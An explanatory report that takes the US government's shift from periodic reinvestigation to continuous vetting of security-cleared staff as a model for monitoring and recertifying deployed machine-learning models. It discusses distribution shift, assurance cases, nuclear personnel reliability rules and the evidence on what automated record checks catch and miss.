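# Continuous vetting of security-cleared staff as a model for recertifying deployed AI systems

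## What are continuous vetting and model recertification?

In continuous vetting, the United States government automatically checks a cleared person's records for as long as the clearance lasts, and investigates when an alert warrants it. This replaced periodic reinvestigation, in which investigators examined each person again every five or ten years. Recertification is an engineering practice in which the authority that approved a system for use later decides whether that approval should stand, because time has passed or because the system, its use or its surroundings have changed.

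Machine-learning models make that second decision difficult. Their behaviour comes from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote, and their performance can decline even when their code stays the same. Full retesting takes time and money, and nobody can tell from the calendar when it is needed. An operator might therefore ask whether monitoring, plus retesting after certain events, could keep a model certified, much as record checks and event-driven investigations now keep a person cleared under the vetting reform.

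### Security clearances

The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) describes a security clearance as a determination that a person is eligible for access to classified information; a clearance alone does not grant access to any particular file. CDSE's *Receive and Maintain Your National Security Eligibility*, a training booklet for Defense Department staff and contractors, lists three levels: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Officials called adjudicators decide whether a person is eligible. Under the federal rule in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, they examine "a sufficient period of a person's life" and must reach an affirmative determination, so finding nothing unfavourable is not enough.

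A background investigation covers a person's past, but the government relies on it to trust them in the future, so it has to check again at some point. Suppose a clerk on a five-year cycle falls into serious debt three months after an investigation closes. Under periodic reinvestigation, the government might not notice for another 57 months, whereas an automated credit check could raise an alert soon after the debt reaches a credit file. But automated checks cover less than an investigator can. If the same clerk starts drinking heavily, and no arrest or unpaid bill follows, the databases won't show it, while an investigator who talks to colleagues and neighbours might hear of it.

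*Continuous Vetting*, a public page of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), describes the system now in use. Automated checks of criminal, terrorism and financial databases and of public records produce alerts. Staff decide whether each alert is valid, and investigators follow up on those that warrant it. Continuous vetting came with Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform of personnel vetting that began in 2018. *Transforming Security Clearance Policy* (Aftergood, 2021) reports that by early 2021 agencies had enrolled more than two million people, nearly half of everyone with a clearance.

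### Certifying a model

Certifying a model means deciding, on evidence, that people may use it for a stated purpose under stated conditions. This decision is separate from the testing that informs it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes testing, evaluation and the decision to field a system. Testing generates data about how a system behaves under stated conditions, and evaluation judges those data against criteria. An authority, usually outside the test organisation, then weighs that judgement alongside operational need, cost and schedule to decide whether to field the system. The paper covers agentic AI (systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using software tools and a memory), but the same distinction suits simpler models too.

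The authority should have an assurance case, which consists of claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. Take a model that reads chest X-rays and flags bacterial pneumonia. The claim might be that it catches 90% of cases among adults at one hospital, and the evidence might be its results on 2,000 X-rays from last year. The argument is that next year's patients and X-ray machines will be similar enough to last year's for those results to still apply. People tend to leave this argument unwritten, but it is the part that weakens over time. As the hospital changes, the 2,000 results remain an accurate record of the test but become poor evidence of how well the model works there now. Richard and colleagues describe the same problem with military agents, where the evidence stops supporting the claim, so a programme can meet every procedural requirement and still have no good reason to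 expect the tested behaviour in the field.

It also matters what the authority certifies, because a model is usually one component among several. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), who work on vehicles, drones and robots, warn in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that a strong benchmark score for the component does not establish that the whole system behaves correctly or fails safely. They advise writing down, for each learned component, the properties its outputs should have and the assumptions under which engineers expect it to work (sensor quality, environmental conditions, limits on delay). Without such a list, nobody can tell whether a system is operating outside the conditions its certificate covers.

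### Four ways to lose a certification

The most troublesome case is when the model stays the same but the world around it changes. For example, the hospital buys new machines, its patients grow older, or a new disease arrives. Engineers have long assumed that test evidence stays valid until someone declares a change to the configuration. Richard and colleagues call this assumption "evidence currency" and consider it fragile even for ordinary deployed models, because populations and environments change and because a model's outputs can feed back into the data it later receives.

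Retraining is easier to see. Developers fit the model to newer data, which produces a different model with the same name. The old test results were measured on the previous version, and the new one may perform better on average but worse for some group of patients.

The software around the model can also change. The model file can stay identical while an engineer changes how the system compresses images before the model receives them, or the score above which the screen shows a warning. For agents, this surrounding software includes prompts, tools and stored memory, which makes it less clear what "frozen" means. Richard and colleagues describe an imagined naval system that maintains a picture of the ships in an area from one watch to the next. It passes on its own earlier inferences together with the raw observations, without marking which is which. Nobody has altered the software and the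 version number is the same, so nothing prompts revalidation, yet the system now relies on stored material that did not exist when testers examined it. Freezing the memory would restore the tested configuration, but the system could then no longer carry an updated picture from watch to watch, which is what the navy wanted it to do.

Finally, the way a model is used can change. Suppose the hospital adopted the X-ray model to decide which images a radiologist should read first, but later begins sending home patients whose images the model did not flag. The model, software and patients have not changed, but when the model misses a case, a sick person now goes untreated instead of waiting some hours longer. Measuring the model's inputs or accuracy would not reveal this, because the change is in what people do with the output.

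Retraining a system, changing its software or putting it to a new use normally involves a human decision, so an organisation can require whoever makes that decision to report it. A reporting rule can't cover changes in the world that nobody decided on, so monitoring has to detect them. Agents with memories can also change internally without such a decision, so monitoring has to detect those changes too.

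### Three kinds of distribution shift

Statisticians describe changes in the world through the data that reach the model. Write *x* for the input (the X-ray) and *y* for the outcome (whether the patient has bacterial pneumonia). The data follow a joint distribution P(*x*, *y*), which splits in two ways:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*) P(*x* | *y*)

Here P(*y* | *x*) is the probability of the outcome given the input, and P(*x* | *y*) is the probability of the input given the outcome. A distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution the model meets in use and the one it was developed or tested on. The three standard kinds of shift differ in which part of the joint distribution changes and which part stays the same.

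In an input shift, or covariate shift, the mix of inputs P(*x*) changes while P(*y* | *x*) stays the same. Suppose the model is right on 95% of images from the hospital's fixed X-ray room and 80% of images from portable bedside machines. If 90% of the test images came from the fixed room, overall accuracy in the test was 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 93.5%. A year later, half of all images come from portable machines, and overall accuracy is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 80% = 87.5%, although the model's accuracy on each kind of image has not changed. If it had scored 95% on both kinds, the same shift would not have affected overall accuracy, so it is useful to distinguish distribution shift (a change in the data) from performance drift (a change in how well the model does its task).

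An outcome shift, or label shift, changes how common the outcome is, P(*y*), but not what patients with or without it look like, P(*x* | *y*). Suppose a model flags 90% of patients with pneumonia and wrongly flags 10% of those without it. If 200 of 1,000 patients are ill, it flags 180 ill people and 80 healthy ones, so 69% of flags are correct. If only 20 in 1,000 are ill in summer, it flags 18 ill people and 98 healthy ones, so about 16% of flags are correct. Overall accuracy is 90% in both seasons, so someone monitoring only accuracy would miss that most summer flags are false alarms.

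The remaining kind, concept shift, changes the relation between input and outcome, P(*y* | *x*), even if the inputs look the same. Suppose the model assigns an 80% probability of bacterial pneumonia to images with a hazy pattern, and 80 of 100 patients with the haze have it. The model is well calibrated on these images because its predicted probability matches the observed frequency. A vaccine then halves the bacterial cases, while a new virus produces the same haze in 40 other patients. The model still assigns 80% to each of the 100 hazy images, but only 40 of the patients have bacterial pneumonia. An input monitor would detect no change, so the error could be found only from the diagnoses, which arrive later.

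Real changes mix these kinds of shift. The summer example shows some overlap, since the chance that a flagged patient has pneumonia differs between July and January. It still counts as an outcome shift because pneumonia looks the same on the image in both months.

### The Personnel Reliability Program

People who guard, maintain or might launch American nuclear weapons must meet stricter requirements than those for a security clearance. The Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) requires a certifying official to review each candidate's security investigation and personnel file, take medical advice based on health records, and conduct a personal interview before the candidate starts such duties. The official must then observe the person on a "frequent and consistent" basis and consider reports from peers. Doubts can lead to suspension, initially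 for up to three months and for a year at most, or to decertification, which a second official reviews. Someone who moves to another nuclear post is interviewed again. After a period without observation, the official has to make up for the gap, for instance with extra drug screening or a check of criminal and credit records. Staff in nuclear command and control posts also face random polygraph examinations, according to the trade site ClearanceJobs (2025). The programme covered 12,000 people in the Air Force alone in 2012, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

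The reliability programme resembles model certification more closely than an ordinary clearance does. A clearance concerns trustworthiness, so a person with Top Secret eligibility may still be a poor analyst. The reliability programme also requires people to be mentally alert and technically proficient. An official may take a missile officer off duty because of prescribed painkillers, without suggesting that the officer is at fault. A model whose accuracy has slipped is closer to that case than to a case of spying.

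AI is moving into the same institutions. FAS's *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a policy proposal, notes that AI is already entering some components of nuclear command, control and communications. Officers quoted in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* want to use it to process intelligence and speed up decisions, but insist that a machine alone will never decide to use nuclear weapons. Falcone (2019), in *Machine Learning Systems in Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Architecture*, gives the example of a classifier that removes false missile tracks from warning data. He also expects operators to examine the remaining tracks more closely, since they pay less attention to each one when many are false.

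The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2024) sets out a single programme for certifying both people and software for nuclear work. Software is usually reviewed when a change is declared. Under the U.S. Air Force's *MIL-STD-1822A(USAF) Appendix B*, a system's manager issues a statement about a planned modification, and the responsible offices decide whether it affects certification. Falcone's classifier would count as software, but its performance could decline without any modification to declare. Continual observation is meant to catch this kind of decline in people.

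In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) propose personnel security as a pattern for AI in organisations generally, with screening before an organisation trusts a system and monitoring afterwards. Applying this pattern to nuclear command is a further step. One alternative there, proposed in a War on the Rocks article, is to borrow from civil nuclear safety regulation and set a numerical ceiling on the probability of an accidental launch. Martin and Mercer also acknowledge that many personnel-security practices have little empirical evidence behind them, and that ordinary pre-employment checks do not map directly onto an AI system.

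The comparison is therefore a hypothesis, and each pairing in it depends on a condition that could turn out false.

| For a cleared person | For a deployed model | The pairing holds only if |
|---|---|---|
| Automated record check | Monitor of inputs, outputs or results | the monitored quantity moves when performance falls |
| Alert that needs review | Alert that needs review | reviewers can sort real trouble from false alarms in time |
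| Periodic reinvestigation | Full revalidation on fresh evidence | monitoring catches enough of what the full check would find |
| Suspension from duties | Withdrawal from service | someone or something else can do the work meanwhile |

The comparison depends mostly on pairing reinvestigation with revalidation, and the two American programmes differed on reinvestigation. Trusted Workforce 2.0 set out to end reinvestigations at fixed intervals for the cleared workforce as a whole. The reliability programme's manual, as amended in May 2022, kept a reinvestigation every five years, even though superiors were already monitoring the people it covered.

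## How did continuous vetting replace periodic reinvestigation?

Officials changed what counts as complying with the rule that cleared staff must undergo periodic reinvestigation, though no president has repealed the rule. They first added automated checks between reinvestigations, then let agencies postpone reinvestigations for people whom the checks covered, and finally accepted the checks in place of reinvestigation.

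### From the 1995 order to record checks

The rule requiring periodic reinvestigation comes from Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in August 1995. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a 2026 article by Jones for cleared job-seekers, quotes the order's statement that cleared employees "shall be the subject of periodic reinvestigations" and notes that it leaves their frequency to a separate standards document. Officials could therefore change the timing later without a new executive order.

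Investigators used to re-examine people with Top Secret clearances every five years and those with Secret clearances every ten. New investigative standards in 2012 set five years for both groups, but the government delayed applying the shorter interval to Secret holders, according to *Personnel Vetting*, a December 2021 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. Meanwhile, a backlog of cases extended the Top Secret interval to six years. The six-year interval still applied in March 2020, when DCSA (2020) told contractors when to submit reinvestigation requests.

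The 2012 standards also introduced continuous evaluation, a narrower forerunner of continuous vetting that used automated record checks to supplement reinvestigation for the riskiest posts. It began on a small scale, with December 2016 guidance requiring more than 70 agencies to run a credit check and an FBI criminal-history check on at least 5% of the people eligible for Top Secret access.

In January 2017 President Obama signed an order that made such checks a presidential requirement. It added a section to the 1995 order under which everyone eligible for classified access "shall be subject to continuous evaluation". It also added a broader idea, continuous vetting, to a 2008 order on personnel vetting. Under continuous vetting, agencies would review the background of anyone in the workforce, including people without clearances, "at any time" to check whether they still met the requirements.

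On 12 January 2018, the Director of National Intelligence issued Security Executive Agent Directive 6 (SEAD 6), which set out how agencies should run continuous evaluation. Guidelines that followed in March listed seven categories of records to check. Continuous evaluation was still an addition to the old system. The Department of Commerce's staff page, *Continuous Evaluation*, describes a process that "supplements and enhances, but does not replace" the established ones. Similarly, if an operator adds monitors to a model but still retests it every year, the next full test can find a decline that the monitors miss.

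### The backlog and the memorandum of February 2020

In April 2018 the government's main investigative service had about 725,000 investigations pending. That June, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which together set vetting policy, authorised agencies to defer some reinvestigations. People still filled in the standard security questionnaire, the SF-86, when a reinvestigation fell due. Under the procedure DCSA (2020) describes, staff screened the answers for risk and either enrolled the person in continuous evaluation or ordered a reinvestigation. People whose reinvestigations were overdue kept their eligibility while they stayed enrolled, so their clearance no longer depended on the date of their last investigation.

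ODNI's *Transforming Federal Personnel Vetting* (2020), a memorandum that the heads of both offices signed on 3 February, went further. It "deemed" people in a compliant continuous vetting programme to have met the reinvestigation requirement if their last investigation was at the level for a Confidential, Secret or Top Secret clearance. Mark Frownfelter, a senior counterintelligence official, told Government Executive (2020) that he considered this move away from reinvestigation the most important element of the reform.

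A memorandum was enough to end periodic reinvestigation because the 1995 order didn't set an interval between reinvestigations. The regulation for contractors doesn't set one either, as Jones points out, so guidance could end their reinvestigations too.

The memorandum let enrolment replace a reinvestigation only under certain conditions. The person's file had to contain nothing that called their eligibility into question. Their agency had to run the required checks at set minimum frequencies and combine the results with its own information, such as records of security violations. It also had to certify in writing that its monitoring programme met the standards, accept audits, and report every quarter how many alerts remained unresolved and their average age. An operator who wanted similar relief for a model would need to produce evidence about the monitors as well as the model.

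The released text, parts of which ODNI blacked out, does not compare what record checks detect with what reinvestigations detect. It presents the substitution as a way to reduce the number of pending investigations and adopt the reform early. Nearly two years later, GAO found that ODNI had still not assessed how well agencies' continuous evaluation programmes performed.

The backlog figures don't show whether continuous vetting works, because deferring reinvestigations shortens the queue either way. A week before the two officials signed, pending investigations had already fallen below 214,000, and in March 2021 they stood at about 210,000. ODNI officials credited the 2018 and 2020 measures with part of the overall fall, which is plausible.

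### Three stages: 1.25, 1.5 and 2.0

Many agencies could not meet the new standard immediately, so ODNI and OPM added a less demanding version in January 2021. The reform now has three numbered stages, which officials call maturity states. The table follows GAO's account of them.

| Stage | Automated record checks | The agency's own information | Effect on reinvestigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | Three: eligibility, terrorism, crime | Used where available | Agencies may defer it |
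| 1.5 | Seven: the same three plus foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, credit and public records | Required | Enrolment satisfies the requirement |
| 2.0 | A full suite, run through a new IT system | Expected to be required | Continuous vetting replaces it |

On 1 October 2021 DCSA announced that it had enrolled every Defense Department clearance holder in continuous vetting. In the agency's own account, *DCSA Enrolls U.S. Security Clearance Holders in Continuous Vetting Program*, Reff (2021) wrote that stage 1.25 removes the requirement for reinvestigations. GAO's reading was that agencies at that stage could only defer reinvestigations, which did not satisfy the requirement. The milestone was also narrower than "full enrolment" suggests, because people enrolled only at stage 1.25 had no credit checks that would raise an alert if they fell deep into debt.

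Stage 1.5 added credit and the other missing categories. The Performance Accountability Council (2022), the interagency body that runs the reform, reported that agencies had enrolled over 2.9 million people at that level by mid-2022. This was a little over 65% of the number due by the end of that September.

Stage 2.0 has slipped much further. Reff gave October 2023 as the target for the finished system. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) reports that the national security workforce is at stage 1.5. The council expects the move to 2.0 in fiscal year 2028, once developers have added new capabilities to the National Background Investigation Services, the IT system meant to support it. The government has retired periodic reinvestigation before finishing the full version of its replacement.

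### The last reinvestigations

Reinvestigation ended for different groups at different times. DCSA's *Industry Continuous Vetting Guidance* (2022) told contractors that the agency would no longer periodically reinvestigate their cleared staff. In fiscal year 2024, agencies began enrolling staff in "public trust" positions, who could damage confidence in the government but not national security, in continuous vetting. By mid-2026, about 78% of the whole vetted workforce was enrolled.

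At the end of June 2026 DCSA withdrew its periodic reinvestigation products altogether, "with only a few limited exceptions", according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The report also counts the reinvestigations scheduled in each quarter. (The federal fiscal year starts in October, so its second quarter runs from January to March.)

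| Fiscal quarter | Periodic reinvestigations scheduled |
|---|---|
| 2025, second | 7,716 |
| 2025, third | 2,811 |
| 2025, fourth | 1,364 |
| 2026, first | 337 |
| 2026, second | 100 |
| 2026, third | 73 |

That is a fall of 99% in five quarters, but it covers only the end of the transition, since contractors had left the old system years earlier. The counts also leave out work already under way. Agencies scheduled only 337 new reinvestigations of any kind in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, but Jones estimated from an unlabelled chart that they completed roughly 5,200 national security reinvestigations that quarter, which came from earlier requests.

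The Performance Accountability Council reports that, until new investigative products are available, agencies still conduct some full national security reinvestigations, mainly to resolve significant issues that continuous vetting finds. The closest equivalent for an AI model would be for its operator to stop scheduling full revalidations but still order one after a serious alert.

### Where an alert comes from

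Suppose police arrest an engineer at a defence contractor for drunk driving. She holds a Secret clearance, and her employer has enrolled her in continuous vetting. How would the government find out about the arrest?

An automated record check starts from data that identify her, such as her name, date of birth, Social Security number, past addresses and passport details. As ODNI's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2024) explains, a system compares these with government databases and commercial public records, and also reviews credit bureau data. The seven categories at stage 1.5 cover:

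- **eligibility**, meaning her current clearance status;
- **terrorism**;
- **foreign travel**;
- **suspicious financial activity**;
- **criminal activity**;
- **credit**, from the credit bureaus;
- **public records**, such as court judgments, liens and bankruptcies.

Three of the seven are largely about money, and none deals directly with health or conduct at work. Agencies are supposed to fill some of these gaps with their own information. The ODNI memorandum requires them to add security violations, misconduct investigations, insider-threat reports, monitoring of government computer use, and anything the cleared person or someone else reports.

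Coverage can differ even within a category. When GAO reported in 2021, ODNI and DCSA each ran a checking system, and the systems used different sources for the same kinds of record. DCSA's system, Mirador, covered at least the three categories of stage 1.25, while ODNI's covered all seven.

The public does not know how often each check runs, because ODNI blacked out the minimum frequencies in the memorandum when it released the document in 2021. GAO says only that the systems check some records daily and others monthly. Even so, continuous vetting finds anything that reaches a database much sooner than periodic reinvestigation did. If an event is equally likely at any point in the cycle, the average wait for the next reinvestigation is two and a half years on a five-year cycle and five years on a ten-year cycle, compared with about two weeks for a monthly check. The total delay also includes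 the time a court or lender takes to enter the record, which more frequent checks cannot shorten.

Agencies learn of arrests more quickly through Rap Back, an FBI service that keeps an enrolled person's fingerprints and compares them with other prints in its database. "Rap" stands for "record of arrest and prosecution". When police fingerprint our engineer and send the prints in, the service matches them and notifies the agency responsible for her, without anyone having to search for her name.

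ODNI and OPM required enrolment in Rap Back in January 2021, but most contractors had to wait. DCSA (2026) planned to start on 1 April 2026 with contractor staff whose fingerprints it had held since May 2018 or later, followed by those whose prints the FBI had held since June 2010 or later. It had set no date for staff without prints on file. If the engineer were in this last group, the agency would depend on the ordinary criminal-record check or on her own report.

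### From alert to decision

The arrest notice is only an alert. DCSA divides what follows into assessment, investigation and determination.

During assessment, staff check whether the record concerns the right person and contains anything new. If the engineer told her security officer about the arrest on Monday morning, an alert on Tuesday adds little. The Department of Defense encourages people to report problems themselves, preferably before an alert arrives.

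It can be hard for reviewers to tell whether an incident is new when the old file no longer exists. OPM's *Non-Sensitive Continuous Vetting Enrollment and Purged Records* (2025) gives a rule for people in jobs without national security duties. Reviewers treat an incident as already known if it took place before the last investigation was complete, and as new if it took place afterwards. New incidents need investigation and a decision. The rule is practical, but it assumes that the earlier investigators found everything, so an offence they missed would count as known. A monitoring team could make the same mistake with a model if it assumed that the original test had caught every fault present at the time.

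ClearanceJobs' *Rap Back Notification in DISS and Your Clearance* (2026) reports that reviewers resolve many alerts at this stage without any effect on eligibility. It adds that a Rap Back entry in a person's clearance record does not necessarily mean the person was arrested, since it can simply mark a completed review.

If the alert is serious enough, investigators gather more facts. OPM's *Continuous Vetting for Non-Sensitive Public Trust Positions* (2023) explains that agencies handle such alerts much as they handled bad news from a reinvestigation. The investigative standards set out which issues call for further work, which might include interviews with the person, colleagues or personal references. Continuous vetting changed what prompts these interviews more than what happens in them. For the engineer, investigators might ask whether the arrest was a single lapse or part of a drinking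 problem.

Adjudicators then decide whether to uphold, suspend or revoke her eligibility. The ODNI memorandum gives every alert one of four statuses:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Not Yet Resolved | The alert is open and nobody has assigned an outcome |
| Closed, No Action Taken | Reviewers weighed its effect on eligibility and saw no need to act at this time |
| Closed, Exception Assigned | The person's eligibility now carries a condition or waiver |
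| Closed, Eligibility Suspended or Revoked | The person loses eligibility, temporarily or for good |

For example, if adjudicators let the engineer keep her clearance on condition that she completes a treatment programme, her alert would close with an exception.

These categories suit the administration of clearances, but they would be a poor way to judge the alerts. The fourth status combines suspensions, which officials may later lift, with revocations. "No Action Taken" can describe an arrest that happened but did not matter much, and there is no separate status for a record that belonged to someone else with a similar name, so counts of the four statuses cannot show how often the checks raise false alarms. A team that monitors a model would do better to record separately whether an alert was correct and whether it called for action. False matches call for a better monitor, whereas true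 but harmless alerts may only need a higher threshold.

### What stayed on the calendar

Continuous vetting did not remove every fixed interval. Under DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026), guidance for contractors dated 22 April, cleared staff must submit a new questionnaire every five years, whatever their level of clearance. Secret holders, who used to face reinvestigation every ten years, must now submit the form twice as often.

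The 2022 guidance had already set the same five-year interval. The April 2026 document changed the starting point of the five years from the date of enrolment to the date of the last questionnaire.

DCSA says it keeps the form because current information from the person improves both the automated checks and what it calls "periodic time-based checks". If the engineer has married, changed her name and moved to another state, a search on her old details may find nothing, which would look the same as a clean record. The form can also reveal problems directly, and in public trust posts OPM tells agencies to follow up any troubling answer as an issue in its own right. OPM describes the five-year interval as a stopgap until technology allows people to report changes almost as they happen, or to complete an annual update.

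Some checks in continuous vetting are time-based. A 2021 briefing from the Department of Energy lists employment checks, local criminal record checks and an interview with the cleared person, each at least every five years. The February 2020 memorandum also required employment checks and interviews, though ODNI blacked out how often. OPM's description for public trust posts includes investigative work "at certain time intervals" and after certain life events. ODNI's 2024 notice adds surveys, which agencies collect periodically from staff and their supervisors to identify risks early.

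American officials ended the scheduled reinvestigation as a single product but kept some of its parts on a timetable, so the reform is not an example of monitoring replacing every scheduled check. Most of the parts they kept are ones that databases handle badly, such as asking the person directly. The five-year interviews can catch problems only if agencies conduct them, and public documents do not show how consistently they do.

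Continuous vetting still depends on an initial investigation. OPM allows agencies to enrol someone who holds a non-sensitive post only after an investigation at the right level has ended favourably. If the central record is missing but the agency has proof of that investigation, it can enrol the person after collecting a new form and new fingerprints. If the agency has no proof, it must order a new investigation first.

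Under the ODNI memorandum, an agency that had no authority to investigate for itself, and did not obtain continuous vetting from an authorised provider, had to keep reinvestigating its staff, even if it found this slow or expensive. This was a practical concern for smaller agencies. When GAO interviewed officials in late 2020, neither the Peace Corps nor the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could get access to the systems it needed for stage 1.5, and both planned to buy DCSA's lighter service instead. The same rule for AI models would make scheduled revalidation the default, and an operator whose monitoring did not meet the standard would have to return to scheduled revalidation.

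## What has continuous vetting found, and what has it missed?

Continuous vetting has found many problems that agencies did not know about, often years before the next reinvestigation was due. The evidence on how many it misses is much weaker, because there seems to be no public study in which investigators fully re-examined people the automated checks had already covered.

### Three years sooner, or seven

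DCSA estimates that continuous vetting identifies problematic behaviour three years earlier on average in high-risk posts and seven years earlier in moderate-risk posts, according to a Performance Accountability Council publication. The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025) gives the same figures for Top Secret and Secret clearances. Neither publication explains how DCSA calculated the figures or how many cases it used.

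Much of the gain comes from no longer waiting for the next scheduled check. If incidents are spread evenly over time, the average wait is half the interval. For Top Secret holders, the six-year interval of the backlog years gives an average of three years, which matches DCSA's figure. For Secret holders, the ten-year interval gives five years, while DCSA's figure is seven. The difference could arise because incidents cluster early in the cycle, since many Secret holders are young service members who were investigated when they enlisted. A soldier arrested in his second year would be eight years from a reinvestigation, but he might leave the Army long before then, so counting all eight years as delay avoided would be generous.

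A yearly search of the same databases would have achieved most of this improvement. It would cut the average wait to six months, saving two years on a five-year cycle and four and a half on a ten-year one. Searching monthly instead of yearly would save only about five more months. An operator who already retests a model every year can therefore expect to save much less time by monitoring it, though a faulty model could still do a lot of harm in those months.

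DCSA's estimate also doesn't come from a controlled comparison, with some staff assigned to the old system and others to the new one, of how long each took to find the same kinds of problem. If DCSA assumed that agencies would otherwise have learned nothing until the next reinvestigation, its figures are too high, because people do report their own arrests and debts, and police sometimes contact employers.

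The cases that officials cite have this weakness. In October 2021 DCSA's director, William Lietzau, described an alert about a fugitive warrant for attempted murder, which arrived five and a half years before the person's next reinvestigation. Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program* reported that the incident had happened only the day before, and that DCSA's work with the police led to an arrest. That was a success, but police were already looking for the person, and the employer would probably have learned of an arrest for attempted murder well within five years. Lietzau's other example, in Federal Times' *All DoD security clearance holders are now subject to continuous vetting* (2021), was an employee already under investigation for ties to a terrorist organisation. The alert came three days after enrolment and perhaps eight years before a reinvestigation.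 Here the automated check usefully passed on something that another part of the government had already discovered.

### How much of it was new?

Before continuous vetting existed, the Army tested automated checks with a prototype called the Automated Continuous Evaluation System. According to National Security Law Firm's *What is the new Continuous Evaluation Program for Security Clearance Holders*, the pilot covered about 3,400 service members, civilian employees and contractors, about 22% of whom had unreported derogatory information. A 2014 White House budget office review gave the exact figures as 731 of 3,370 people. For 99 of the 731, or 3% of the sample, the information was serious enough to lead to a suspended or revoked clearance.

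The pilot is good evidence that people had failed to report things that were recorded in databases. But it was a single search covering the whole period since each person's last investigation, so the 22% is not a yearly rate. The Performance Accountability Council's recent figure is about 1.13 new actionable alerts per hundred people each quarter. Over five years that would be about 23 alerts per hundred people, which is close to the pilot's result, although one person can generate several alerts.

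The pilot also had no comparison group, so the published results cannot show what the Army would have found by reinvestigating the same 3,370 people. Investigators might have found most of the 99 serious cases, and they might have found others that had left no trace in the databases.

DCSA received about 190,000 alerts in fiscal year 2022, and about 110,000 of them (58%) concerned issues nobody had previously reported, according to ClearanceJobs. Figures for contractors a year earlier are harder to interpret. *8,000 Continuous Vetting Alerts Were Not Reported Beforehand by Clearance Holders*, on the ClearanceJobs Blog, gives 19,000 alerts on 14,000 people, with 8,000 unreported. That is 42% if the 8,000 are alerts and 57% if they are people, and neither matches the blog's own figure of 48%.

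A high share of alerts with new information suggests that agencies could not rely on self-reporting, but the share can also rise because checks become faster. If a contractor is arrested on Monday and plans to tell her security officer on Wednesday, an alert on Tuesday counts as previously unknown, whereas a slower check would have found the arrest already on file.

The 58% is the share of alerts that were new, not the share of problems that continuous vetting catches. If another 50,000 cleared people had developed serious problems that year that left no record, the number of alerts and the share that were new would have been the same. To estimate what the checks miss, someone has to look for problems among people who generated no alert.

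### RAND's study and the missing test

RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, studied automated checks shortly before they replaced reinvestigation. For *Assessing Continuous Evaluation Approaches for Insider Threats*, a report for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, Luckey, Stebbins and colleagues (2019) reviewed documents and earlier research, interviewed experts and compared cost estimates. They called the project exploratory and described the effectiveness of existing programmes as "somewhat obscure", because agencies had not yet published most of their results.

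Luckey and colleagues still saw promise in the approach, which they thought could cost less over time and focus investigators on people with a possible problem. They expected the data to be much like what investigators already reviewed, with the change mainly in how often someone looked at it. They also concluded that technical measures alone could not prevent or detect insider threats, and that continuous evaluation could improve the existing system without completely replacing it. The February 2020 memorandum went further by letting enrolment satisfy the reinvestigation requirement.

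Government auditors have asked for better evidence for years. In 2017 GAO found that ODNI had no plan for measuring how well continuous evaluation performed, and four years later ODNI still had not assessed it. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found a similar problem across the whole vetting process. ODNI's overall goal, to "establish and maintain a trusted workforce", was too broad for comparing planned results with actual ones. Officials told GAO they used their data to assess progress only on timeliness.

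A direct test of how much the checks miss would be fairly simple. Agencies could pick a few thousand enrolled people at random, reinvestigate them fully and see how many of the serious problems they found had already been flagged by the checks. If investigators found 40 serious problems and the checks had already flagged 30 of them, the checks would have caught 75% of the problems investigators found. The test would still leave out anything that both methods missed, but it would be far more informative than a count of alerts.

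Such a comparison became harder once DCSA withdrew its reinvestigation products. Most of the remaining full reinvestigations follow alerts, so they reveal little about people who generated none. An operator who stops routine revalidation of a model and revalidates only after an alert would have the same difficulty. It would be better to run alert monitoring and routine revalidation side by side for a while before giving one up.

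### Surveys and unreliable data

In 2024 GAO asked agencies and contractors whether the reform had changed their ability to manage risk while bringing in new staff. GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025) covers 45 agencies, which together employ about 80% of federal staff, and a sample of 626 contractors.

| Answer | Agencies | Contractors (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Improved | 51% | 22% |
| No change | 27% | 45% |
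| Reduced | 9% | 8% |
| No basis to judge | 13% | 25% |

Agencies named timely information about their people as the main benefit, and credited continuous vetting and the FBI's fingerprint service with providing it. But the question in the table is about hiring, while continuous vetting covers people already in the job. The answers are also opinions, and security officers can't know about problems that went undetected. Contractors may have been less positive partly because they receive less information. About 35% of them reported difficulty learning about investigations that followed alerts.

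GAO also learned that enrolment did not always mean checks were running. By March 2025 agencies had enrolled more than 53,700 people in public trust posts, but DCSA's director confirmed that some enrolled personnel were not being continuously vetted. In February 2026 GAO told Congress that a third of the agencies it surveyed said delays to the new IT system had disrupted continuous vetting. In mid-2026 the Performance Accountability Council rated its own progress on managing risk "Poor", citing delays to improvements in continuous vetting.

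A December 2025 GAO audit found that 36 of 42 statistics (86%) on how long clearances take, all from one quarter of 2024, were inaccurate. That figure is not an error rate for alerts, and it doesn't directly bear on the three- and seven-year estimates.

One mistake at DCSA accounted for 30 of the 36 errors. ODNI's rules required agencies to set aside the 10% of cases that took longest from start to finish, then calculate the average time for each phase from the remaining cases. DCSA instead removed the slowest 10% separately for each phase, which made the process look faster than it was. At the General Services Administration, for example, the average for the opening phase was calculated as 28 days instead of 36. DCSA used this method from fiscal year 2020 and corrected it for data from fiscal year 2025 onwards.

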